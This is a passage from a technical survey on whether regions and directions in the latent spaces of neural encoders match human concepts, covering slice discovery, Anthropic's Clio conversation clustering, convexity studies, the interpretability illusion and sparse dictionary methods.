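| Equal widths | 58.3% | 47.5% | 25.2% |

Reducing the weight of the density term, by raising λ_H from 0.65 to 0.90, had a similar effect. Coverage rose to 89.8 per cent and agreement to 43.5 per cent. Sparse places along a single attribute evidently do not always separate one kind of animal from another. The paper argues that cuts in sparse places make the rules more robust to noise, but it tests robustness only for its own method.

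### Finding the inputs on which a model fails

Regions of latent space can also help engineers find slices, which are groups of inputs that a model handles badly. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to rely on the chest drains used in treatment, and then miss patients who have no drain yet. The inputs in a slice usually aren't labeled with the property they share, so engineers have to discover the slice.

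*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) searches for slices in the latent spaces of encoders trained on inputs paired with text. It uses CLIP for photographs, ConVIRT and a CLIP-style encoder for X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and another CLIP-style encoder for recordings of brain activity paired with neurologists' reports. All four were trained contrastively, although the last one's loss also included a small term for classifying seizures.

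Domino doesn't use density-based clustering. It fits a mixture of bell curves that also takes account of each input's true label y and the model's prediction ŷ:

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where Sⱼ is group j and zᵢ is the vector of input i. The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those in which predictions differ most from the true labels.

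Suppose a classifier in the running example calls everything on grass a dog. It gets the sheep wrong, and no density threshold puts the dogs on grass in a region without the sheep. Domino could put the sheep in a different group because their labels and predictions disagree. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, so a label ten times as probable in one group as in another favors the first group by a factor of ten billion. A Domino slice therefore reflects the classifier's mistakes as well as the similarity of the inputs, and need not be a dense region.

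To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class from the slice's average vector. It then chooses the phrase whose text vector has the largest dot product with the difference. The subtraction removes what the slice shares with its class. It also cancels the average image vector, which removes the distortion from the modality gap.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a model that performs badly on a known slice of the data. Domino found 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first suggestion, chosen from thousands of phrases, was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of settings, depending on the type of slice. The name or a synonym was among the top ten suggestions in 49 to 57 per cent. Random choice would almost never succeed, so the suggestions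 are informative, but the first one is usually wrong.

The benefit of contrastive training is less clear. With simulated classifiers, an average of 57% of a slice's top ten images were correct when Domino used CLIP vectors, nine percentage points more than with BiT, a network trained without text. With real classifiers, the two didn't differ. The planted slices also came from existing labels, so the test doesn't show how Domino handles failures that people have no name for.

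Several later methods rely less on regions. *HiBug2* (2025) says that clustering first and describing the clusters afterwards often produces incoherent groups, so it generates visual attributes first. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), HiBug2 then searches combinations of up to three attributes for those with below-average accuracy. CB-SLICE uses concepts to find slices. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to individual objects within images by forming hypotheses about patterns and testing them statistically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) stays closer to Domino and searches for compact groups among CLIP's image vectors. Starting with attributes makes a slice easier to name, but the search can miss a failure whose cause isn't among the attributes.

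### Summarising conversations

Anthropic uses regions of latent space to study how people use its Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reports common patterns without staff having to read individual conversations. Claude first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two. An encoder turns the answers into vectors, k-means groups them into clusters, and Claude names each cluster. Further steps arrange the clusters in a hierarchy and remove private information.

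The encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, which returns 768 numbers. Its developers fine-tuned a pretrained language model with a contrastive loss on pairs of sentences, according to Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2*. Tamkin and colleagues report that the training used more than a billion pairs.

Clio finds concepts without a list of topics, but the question Claude answers about each conversation determines which conversations count as similar. Two requests for help with a wedding speech get similar summaries if the question is about the topic, but could end up far apart if it is about the user's style of prompting. The encoder embeds only the summaries, so the clusters can't reflect anything that Claude left out.

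Tamkin and colleagues describe the data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", and report that k-means works surprisingly well for dividing it into neighbourhoods. Most of the cluster boundaries therefore don't correspond to sparse gaps between dense regions. The clusters can still be useful, as postal districts are in a continuous city.

A cluster may have close neighbours, so its name has to distinguish it from them. Clio gives Claude 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries nearest to its centre that belong to other clusters. Claude is told to write a name that fits the first set and distinguishes it from the second. A good test of a name also requires nearby summaries from outside the cluster, but Clio uses them only to write the name.

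Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3 per cent of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. Names were accurate for 99 per cent of clusters from ordinary conversations and 96 per cent of clusters from conversations that safety systems had flagged. Inaccurate names for flagged conversations were usually too general. Because reviewers checked only the members of each cluster, the results give little evidence of whether names are too broad.

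Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered the conversations, and Claude then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. The match was correct for 94 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84 per cent. The test shows that clusters rarely mix broad topics such as finance and theology, but not whether the finer boundaries make sense, because a cluster that mixed two subjects within finance would still count as correct. The conversations may also be easier to separate than real ones, because Claude wrote them from topic descriptions.

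In a run on one million real conversations, Clio placed more than 10 per cent under web and mobile application development. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Their many similar requests gathered in one cluster, revealing coordination that no single conversation would have shown.

To protect privacy, Clio removes clusters with too few conversations or users, so it cannot report every group of similar conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. The number of clusters also affects which uses are large enough to appear, but Anthropic keeps this number secret because people could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

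## When regions match human concepts

A match between a region and a concept can mean that people can name what the members share, that the region covers the whole concept, or that a model uses the region in its decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, people can easily name a region of dogs on grass, but the region does not cover "dog" if dogs on sofas lie elsewhere, and people's ability to name it does not show that any classifier uses it.

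Most studies that compare latent regions with human categories used encoders without contrastive training. The main exceptions used CLIP's text encoder, the speech model wav2vec 2.0 and some sentence encoders.

### Clusters that people can name

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, tested whether people find clusters from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, meaningful. They took the last-layer vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences in news sentences and divided them into 1,000 clusters by hierarchical clustering. Three annotators saw 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of them (87.1 per cent) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

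The criterion was generous, since a cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any linguistic relation, such as a topic, a grammatical form or a prefix like "anti". Testing annotators on random groups of words would show how often they find such a relation by chance.

The same clusters did much worse on coverage. Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 with standard linguistic categories and counted a match when at least 90 per cent of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Only 30 per cent of the clusters matched a part of speech, and 23 per cent matched a pattern of capital letters. No other set of categories matched more than 10 per cent. When they merged the parts of speech into nine coarse groups, the share of clusters that matched one rose to 50 per cent.

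Even a cluster that matches a concept may cover only part of it, because the 90 per cent rule measures precision and not recall. The tag set has fewer than 50 part-of-speech tags, but 297 clusters matched one, an average of at least six clusters per tag. For example, decimal numbers formed one cluster for percentages and another for sums of money, which are both valid concepts but narrower than "number".

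### Categories and their typical members

Psychologists in the 1970s asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of these ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the vectors of more than 40 language models. The researchers ran k-means with as many clusters as human categories. They measured how well the clusters matched the categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings.

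Average agreement was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates these figures. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the input layers, but their appendix lists no input-layer score above 0.3 for any model it covers. Agreement seems reliably above chance, but its exact level is uncertain.

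They then tested whether typical items lie closer to their category. For each item, they computed the cosine similarity between its vector and the category name's vector, and correlated these similarities with the human ratings. The ranges below cover the three sets of ratings.

| Model | Correlation at the input layer | Correlation at the layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
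| BERT-large | 0.25 to 0.38 | −0.12 to 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 to 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.35 to 0.44 | has only one layer |

This table is weak evidence that contrastive training helps. CLIP, the contrastive model, has the highest single correlation, but it reaches it at its input layer, which holds one fixed vector per token and is furthest from the output that the contrastive loss compares. Most of that correlation is gone at the layer with the best clusters. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, also beat CLIP on two of the three sets.

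A cluster can evidently have roughly the right members but the wrong centre. This is a problem for methods that treat a cluster's centre as the prototype of a concept, as ACE does and as Pandolfo and colleagues suggest.

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a grouping C of the items X by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar e_c\|^2$$

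where I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about its identity, eᵢ is the vector of item i, ē_c is the centre of cluster c, and β is a weight. A lower score means a better balance between few clusters and tight ones. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But k-means looks for exactly the clusters that make the second term small, whereas nobody chose the human categories to suit a model's vectors. Some advantage for k-means was therefore built into the comparison.

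### Tests of convexity

Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts are convex fits human perception well. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, describe convexity as a regular property of categories such as colours, tastes and vowels. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, looked for convexity in five neural networks, which process photographs, speech, text, images of blood cells and recordings of wrist movements.

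They used two measures. For Euclidean convexity, they took two inputs that the model assigned to the same class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their vectors in one layer. They then ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the model still assigned to that class.

Graph convexity uses paths through the data instead of straight lines. Tětková and colleagues linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of vectors on the path that belong to the class. It is 1 if the two members are linked directly and 0 if no path connects them.

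In the running example of twelve images on a circle, with two neighbours per image instead of ten, the four cars have a convexity score of 1. The five dogs score 0.8, because the shortest paths from three of the dogs on grass to the dog on the sofa pass through the sheep. The dogs do not form a dense region at any scale, so a concept can have a high convexity score without forming a dense region.

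Both scores were well above chance in all five networks, and fine-tuning on class labels generally raised them. For graph convexity, chance is about 1 divided by the number of classes. But the classes were the model's own predictions, not human labels. For the networks without fine-tuning, the predictions came from a linear classifier that Tětková and colleagues trained on the last layer. In that layer, Euclidean convexity is a mathematical certainty. The classifier's score for class k is a linear function aₖ, so

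$$a_k(t x + (1-t) y) = t\,a_k(x) + (1-t)\,a_k(y)$$

and if class k has the highest score at both x and y, it also has the highest score everywhere between them. Only the earlier layers can give informative results on this measure. How far the results apply to human concepts depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which was 85.3 per cent for the blood cells before fine-tuning.

Only one of the five networks, wav2vec 2.0, was trained contrastively. It learned to pick the true sound for a masked moment of speech from among decoys, so its loss compares moments rather than whole recordings. The study cannot show whether contrastive training makes regions more convex, because its scores depend on the number of classes and items, which differed between the networks.

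Convexity before fine-tuning also weakly predicted how well the network later recognised each class, with correlations of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a news article from the Technical University of Denmark, states as a general rule that more convex regions lead to better learning. In the supplement to the published paper, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), graph convexity explains 7 per cent of the variation in later recall among the 1,000 image classes and less than 1 per cent in speech. It explains 69 per cent for wrist movements, but there were only four kinds of movement.

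### Human similarity judgements

Convexity concerns the members of one category, but people also judge which categories resemble each other. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compared convexity with these similarity judgments using THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 photographs of objects. People had picked the odd one out of three images over 4.7 million times. A model's odd one out is the image that remains after pairing the two with the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would agree with people 33 per cent of the time. People agree with each other 67 per cent of the time, which is about the most a model could achieve.

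The models were three kinds of image transformer (ViT, BEiT and data2vec) in two sizes, none of them contrastive. The pretrained versions agreed with people only 34.5 to 41.8 per cent of the time in the last layer, and more often in the middle layers. Dorszewski and colleagues note that earlier work on supervised and contrastive models had not found this peak in the middle layers, so the last layer may be a reasonable choice for a contrastive encoder.

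In the first half of the networks, agreement with people rose along with the convexity of 27 broad categories. After fine-tuning on ImageNet classes, the two no longer rose together. In the last layer of the larger BEiT model, fine-tuning raised convexity from 20.2 to 71.7 per cent, while agreement with people fell slightly from 37.0 to 36.3. A network can therefore make each category's region much more convex without arranging the categories as people would.

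Dorszewski and colleagues also adjusted the vectors to fit human judgements. They replaced each vector x with x′ = Wx + b, and chose the matrix W and the vector b to make people's choices as probable as possible. The probability that a and b are the most similar pair among images i, j and k is

$$p(\{a,b\} \mid \{i,j,k\}) = \frac{\exp(x'_a \cdot x'_b)}{\exp(x'_i \cdot x'_j) + \exp(x'_i \cdot x'_k) + \exp(x'_j \cdot x'_k)}$$

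This has the same form as the InfoNCE loss, except that people choose the positive pair. Agreement in the last layer rose by 12 to 15 percentage points, to between 48 and 55 per cent. Convexity rose by 3.1 points on average and fell in one of the six models.

A linear map cannot add information about an image, so the original vectors must already have contained much of what people use to judge similarity, but in directions that had too little influence on the distances between vectors. A search for dense regions depends on those distances, so it could miss a concept that the vectors encode.

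### People differ too

These comparisons treat each human concept as fixed, although people do not all mean the same thing by a word. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, including "plant", "jacket" and "chess", in 100 to 150 characters. They turned the definitions into vectors with all-mpnet-base-v2, the contrastive sentence encoder that Clio also uses. For each concept, they modelled the dissimilarity between the definitions of two people, i and j, as

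$$\frac{1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)}{2} = \alpha + a_i + a_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where α is the average dissimilarity, aᵢ is how much further person i is from everyone else than the average person, and ε is the remainder. They call 1 − α the concept's sharedness. Its idiosyncrasy is the share of the variance that comes from the two personal terms.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", corresponding to average cosine similarities of 0.57 and 0.69 between definitions of the same word. The average similarity between a definition of a rose and a definition of a flower was 0.60, higher than the average between two definitions of a plant. A single distance threshold would therefore have trouble separating "rose" from "flower" while keeping the definitions of "plant" together.

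Idiosyncrasy was between 65 and 73 per cent, which does not necessarily mean that people hold very different concepts. An unusual writing style could place someone's definition far from the centre of the cloud, and therefore far from nearly everyone else's. Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge that they do not know what causes the differences between the vectors.

Participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of a concept, such as a tall oak or a potted orchid for "plant". They chose the description closer to their own definition 63.0 per cent of the time, and the one closer to another participant's definition 60.6 per cent of the time. When asked the same question again, they repeated their answer 89.3 per cent of the time. The vectors therefore contain a little information about personal meaning, but most of what they predict is common to the group. The exact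 figures may not hold more widely, because many participants were students and the study covered only nine concepts.

### Regions that follow background or source

A region can form around the setting of a picture, as with the images on grass, or the bird and the aeroplane against a blue sky. It can also form around the source of the data. When Pandolfo and colleagues mapped seven image collections in the latent space of one model, each collection formed its own cluster. Subject matter explains part of this, since one collection contains only handwritten digits. But three of the collections share many subjects, so differences in how the pictures were made, such as their resolution, may also have contributed. Still, the flower pictures from different collections that shared a region suggest that a concept can sometimes outweigh the source. To check whether a region reflects the source of its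 data, one can compute the lift of each source in the same way as the lift of each concept.

Text clusters can mislead in similar ways. Dalvi and colleagues found a BERT cluster that combined words for female relatives, such as "Moms" and "Granny", with jobs such as "housekeeper" and "Nanny". One member came from a sentence praising the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, which doesn't indicate anyone's sex. Annotators could name the cluster ("feminine roles"), but the name is wrong for some members. The cluster reflects an association that BERT probably learned from its training text.

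### Split and rare concepts

A concept that is split over several clusters may merge into one at a coarser scale. Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators 187 clusters and asked whether each would form a meaningful group with its closest relative in the tree. The annotators said yes for 142, or 76 per cent. Merging works only when the pieces are neighbours, so it would not group the dog on the sofa with the other dogs without also including the sheep. Some splits also come from the training method, as with the 14 clusters that MEGAN2 produced for two patterns.

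Rare concepts are harder to recover. If a region needs at least 100 members and a concept appears in one input out of 10,000, the dataset needs about a million inputs. Researchers may also remove rare items before they start. Dalvi and colleagues kept only words that occurred between two and ten times in their sample, and Yu and colleagues dropped tokens that occurred fewer than five times.

A concept can also be rare in the encoder's training data. Shani and colleagues translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian and repeated the clustering. Larger models agreed better with the human categories in all four languages, but size made no consistent difference in English. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had seen too little text in the other languages. This evidence is indirect, because the models differed in more than how much of that text they had seen. A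 direct test would be to train the same encoder several times, changing only how often one concept appears in the data.

### The interpretability illusion

The apparent meaning of part of a network can depend on the data that researchers use to inspect it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed a large set of sentences to BERT, chose a neuron in its last layer, and read the sentences that activated it most. These often had an obvious theme, such as questions about the meaning of a song. When the researchers used other datasets, the sentences that most activated the same neuron no longer fit that theme. They call this an interpretability illusion and recommend using several datasets.

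Their experiment concerned neurons, but the same thing could happen with regions. When the dataset changes, a region's boundary stays in place but its contents change. In the running example, the arc from 10 to 19 degrees contains four dogs and a sheep. If the encoder places images there because of the grass, a collection of sports photographs might fill the same arc with footballers. People would then call the region "animals" or "football" depending on which collection they had seen.

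*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the illusion for neurons that raise the probability of one particular next word. The inputs that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large text collection with many sources, so a consistent pattern was less likely to be an accident of one source. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active only in one kind of text.

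Adding datasets helps only if they contain inputs that could contradict the name, such as empty lawns for a region called "animals".

### Whether a model uses the region

A region can be easy to name and cover its concept well without affecting any decision. To see what a test of use requires, it helps to divide the network in two, as *Ensuring medical AI safety* does:

$$f(x) = \tilde f(a(x))$$

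The function a maps an input x to its vector at one layer, and f̃ stands for all the later layers. Clustering the vectors gives information about a but not about f̃. To test whether the model uses a region, a researcher has to change a(x), run f̃ on the changed vector, and check whether the output changes.

To test whether a classifier depends on a region of dogs on grass, one could replace the vector of a picture in the region with the vector of a similar picture outside it, such as a dog on a beach. If the classifier then stops predicting "dog", it may have depended on the region. But large changes to a vector can disrupt a network whatever their direction, so the test needs a control that moves the vector equally far in a random direction. Using the vectors of real inputs also helps, because f̃ may behave strangely in parts of the space where no input lies.

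The Euclidean test of Tětková and colleagues is an intervention of this kind, since it takes artificial points on the line between two vectors and has the later layers process them like real ones. Its results suggest that a network often keeps the same decision as a vector moves between two members of a class. However, the network's own decisions defined the classes, so the test does not show that the network uses a region found by clustering.

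Yu and colleagues tested clusters by finding the one that best matched a sentence's main vector, removing its direction from that vector, and measuring how much accuracy a linear classifier lost. The results varied widely. With codebook clusters, the loss was 66.8 per cent for BERT on toxic comments but only 5.7 per cent for Llama 2 on news topics. With hierarchical clusters, Llama 2's accuracy on news topics rose by 7.8 per cent.

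Yu and colleagues trained the stand-in classifier for this test on the original vectors, so the results show what information the vectors contain more than how the language model uses it. Removing any direction along which all the vectors have large components would also harm almost any classifier. This may be why k-means clusters full of punctuation had large effects. Removing an unrelated direction with equally large components would help test this explanation.

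*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* makes a comparison that would be useful in such tests, although it studies attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Removing a head lowered the probability of its associated word more on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had not. An equivalent test of a region would compare the effects of the same change on members and non-members. Alfeo and colleagues' shuffling and Teufel and Friederich's removal of channels are also interventions, but each affects a whole block of the network's vectors rather than a single region.

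A contrastive encoder only outputs vectors, so whether its dense regions affect decisions depends on the system that uses those vectors. A search engine that returns the nearest neighbours of a query depends directly on which vectors lie close together, but a linear classifier may not, because its boundary can pass through a dense region.

### Conditions for a match

The clearest condition for a match is that training rewards the encoder for distinguishing the concept. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), only 30 per cent of the last-layer clusters in ordinary BERT matched a part of speech, compared with 87 per cent in a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. Contrastive training has no such labels, so the distinctions it rewards depend on the choice of positive pairs.

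The data also have to contain enough examples of the concept, in varied settings. If every dog stands on grass, no analysis of the vectors can show whether the region corresponds to dogs. Matches are easier to find for broad categories than for how typical each member is of its category, which the vectors in Shani and colleagues' study reflected poorly. The match also depends on which layer the vectors come from. In models that learn by filling in missing parts of their input, the last layer is often a poor choice.

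People must also agree on the concept. Durstewitz and Buehler collected definitions of concepts in three groups, and the broadest concept in each group ("plant", "clothing" and "game") was the least shared. Broad concepts may therefore need looser regions, and annotators are likely to disagree more about what belongs in them.

The shape of clusters gives some indication of whether they match human concepts before anyone has labelled the data. The supplement to the convexity study reports 24 clusterings of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, made by applying four clustering methods to vectors from data2vec. The graph convexity of the clusters had a correlation of 0.91 with their agreement with the ImageNet labels, measured by adjusted mutual information. The silhouette coefficient, an older measure of cluster separation, had a correlation of 0.86. These correlations could be much lower for an encoder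 such as SimCLR or CLIP, because all 24 clusterings used the same vectors and data2vec is not contrastive.

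## Regions compared with directions

Many researchers look for directions in latent space instead of regions. They assume that each concept has its own direction and that a feature vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A photograph of a dog on grass would then have the "dog" direction plus the "grass" direction, and one could read off either concept even if no similar photograph lay nearby. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, write as

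$$a = \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j$$

where a is the feature vector, the dⱼ are concept directions of length 1, and zⱼ is the strength of concept j. They add three conditions. There are many more directions than coordinates, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few strengths differ from zero.

The last condition makes the first two workable. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions in a larger set must overlap slightly. If 20 concepts are present at strength 1 and their directions overlap only as much as random ones (a cosine of about ±0.044), the other 19 add an error of about 0.19 to the measured strength of any one of them. With 500 concepts present, the error would be about as large as the strength itself.

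### Three ways to find directions

To find a concept activation vector, a researcher collects labelled examples that do and don't show a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their vectors at one layer, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares directions from trained classifiers with a simpler choice, the average vector of the examples that show the concept. That average is also the centre of a region, so a region and a direction can both be defined from the same point.

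A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It turns a vector a into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat a = W_D^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} a), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\hat a - a\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} a)\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and λ sets the penalty on the total strength. Each strength has its own direction in W_D, and these directions form the dictionary. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on CLIP's image vectors and named each direction with whichever of 20,000 common English words had the nearest text vector. In a user study, people found these concepts more consistent than CLIP's individual neurons, but less so when the name's text vector was a poor match for the direction.

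SpLiCE starts from the names. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions, and computed their CLIP text vectors. For each image vector z they solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda\,\|w\|_1$$

where the columns of C are the text vectors and w contains the weights. They first subtract the average image vector from z and the average text vector from each column, because of the modality gap. The solution usually has 5 to 20 words with weights above zero.

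*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with the one Discover-then-Name learns. The fixed dictionary preserves much of CLIP's accuracy at choosing class names, but the vectors rebuilt from it are often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP's vectors that is unrelated to meaning. Another possible reason is that SpLiCE's one- and two-word phrases miss some of what CLIP represents.

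### The counting argument

Suppose images vary in ten independent yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an image is indoors, at night or in colour. Ten directions can describe all the attributes, but representing every combination separately would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. Regions also need far more data. In a collection of 1,000 images where each attribute is present half the time, a researcher can fit each direction to about 500 images with the attribute and 500 without it, while the average region contains about one image. Averaging 100 images per region would require about 100,000 images.

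Merging regions solves only part of the problem, because clusters in Hartigan's tree are always nested or disjoint. "Car" and "red thing" are neither, since some cars are red, some cars are blue, and some red things are dresses. If all the cars form one cluster, the red things cannot form another at any density level. Directions don't have this restriction. For example, one of Rao and colleagues' directions, named "asleep", responded most strongly to sleeping animals of several species.

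A photograph of a dog beside a car is also hard to assign to a region. If the "dog" and "car" directions are perpendicular and the photograph's vector is their average, it lies 45 degrees from each and may be outside both the dog region and the car region. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether CLIP averages in this way by placing one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right. They then found the weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors that best matched the combined image's vector. For ImageNet pictures, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined image's vector.

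This result supports addition, but the match is less impressive than it looks because all of CLIP's image vectors point in broadly similar directions. If any two image vectors had a cosine of 0.5, for instance, the best weighted sum of two unrelated pictures' vectors would have a cosine of 0.58 with the photograph's vector. A method based on regions can also avoid the problem by cutting the photograph into patches, as ACE does, so that the dog and the car each get their own vector.

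### Replies to the counting argument

Real attributes are seldom independent. If each of ten attributes implied the next, only 11 combinations would be possible. The running example has twelve images, which we can describe with ten attributes: dog, sheep, car, bicycle, soup, animal, vehicle, food, grass and sofa. Only six of the 1,024 possible combinations occur. In any collection, the number of occupied combinations cannot exceed the number of inputs. This limit makes regions more practical than the number of possible combinations suggests, but it doesn't help with rare combinations, such as the dog on the sofa.

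Some concepts also don't fit on a line. Hue, for example, runs from red through green and blue back to red, so no single direction can order all the hues. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that earlier studies assessed linearity as a global property of a latent space, and examines it locally instead. A concept may follow a straight line in one neighbourhood and change direction in the next.

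A direction also gives each input a score without setting where the concept begins or ends. For the direction at 14 degrees on the example circle, a cosine threshold of 0.99 selects the five images on grass, while a threshold of 0.7 selects all six animals. With normalised vectors, the inputs above a threshold lie in a ball around the direction, so a direction with a threshold defines a region. These balls can overlap, unlike dense regions at one density level.

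*ConceptBasis* (2026) makes scores for 256 concepts comparable by subtracting each concept's average score in the training set and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 2 then means two standard deviations above average, but someone still has to choose the cut-off. The scores, like density, also depend on the dataset.

### Testing CLIP for structure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether CLIP's vectors have preferred directions. They extracted the main axes along which the vectors vary and dropped the first, which mostly reflects the average. They then used two statistics to compare each image's coordinates with a randomly rotated version, which has the same length but no preferred direction. One statistic measures how far the coordinates depart from a bell curve. The other measures how well a rotation can give each image a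 few large coordinates and many near zero.

For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were well outside the range of the rotated data. The p-values were 0.62 and 0.81 for images of pure noise and 0.55 and 0.60 for random vectors, so the test gave no false positives in either case.

The test cannot settle whether concepts are directions or regions. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples of data with preferred directions is a mixture of two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin, which one could equally describe as two clusters. Their plot of ImageNet images slightly favours directions, since it shows streaks running out from the centre rather than the separate blobs that compact clusters would form.

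### Whether the same directions recur

A direction found in only one training run may be an artefact, just as a cluster may be if it disappears under resampling. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of directions from different random seeds on four models, including CLIP. Their method, ConSDL, finds the best direction strengths for each input separately, whereas a sparse autoencoder estimates them in one step. They paired each direction from one run with a direction from another, then measured the cosine between the two and the correlation between their strengths across inputs.

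The cosine averaged 0.84 and the correlation 0.78 over the four models. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the averages for six kinds of sparse autoencoder, which implies autoencoder averages of about 0.71 and 0.57. They are only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best competitor's on each measure. In a CLIP dictionary of 12,288 directions, about 9,000 recurred across seeds with a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

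Directions that recur across seeds may still be wrong, because a method can produce the same error every time. In tests with artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But the artificial vectors were built as sums of directions, so these tests don't show whether the result holds for concepts with a different shape.

Dictionary size affects how finely a method divides concepts, much as the radius or density level does for regions. A small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP had one direction for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six related directions, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies.

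### Concepts within concepts

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found directions within the vectors for a single concept. Their starting model learns from labels and gives each labelled concept its own vector. The vector for "contains vegetables", for example, may also carry information about onions and carrots. They split the inputs by whether the model predicted vegetables and trained a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each direction an autoencoder learned was a candidate sub-concept.

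They also describe clustering as an option for sub-concepts that exclude one another. This is sensible because an animal can't be both a dog and a sheep, whereas a dish can contain both onions and carrots, so their directions should be able to add up.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, arranged directions from a CLIP-based encoder into a hierarchy by checking which concepts occur in the same image patches. For concepts j and j′ they compute

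$$D = \frac{\text{total strength of } j \text{ in patches where } j' \text{ is active}}{\text{total strength of } j \text{ in all patches}}$$

If D is at least 0.75, j′ becomes a parent of j. "Leatherback turtle" can therefore be a child of "turtle". A concept can have several parents, which Hartigan's tree does not allow.

Using whole images would produce misleading parents. In the running example, four of the five dogs are on grass, and four of the five images with grass show dogs. If all strengths are equal, D is 0.8 both ways, so "dog" and "grass" become each other's parents. Wittenmayer and colleagues use patches to avoid such accidental links, since a patch of lawn beside a dog does not necessarily activate "dog".

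### Regions with their own directions

Several methods combine regions with directions. Semantic fields give each cluster its own subspace. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues reserve a subspace for each broad concept during training, with some axes for labelled sub-concepts and others left free. Their "nape colour" subspace for birds had labelled axes for black, green, red and white. The free axis picked out birds with blue napes, which the researchers had included without labelling the colour.

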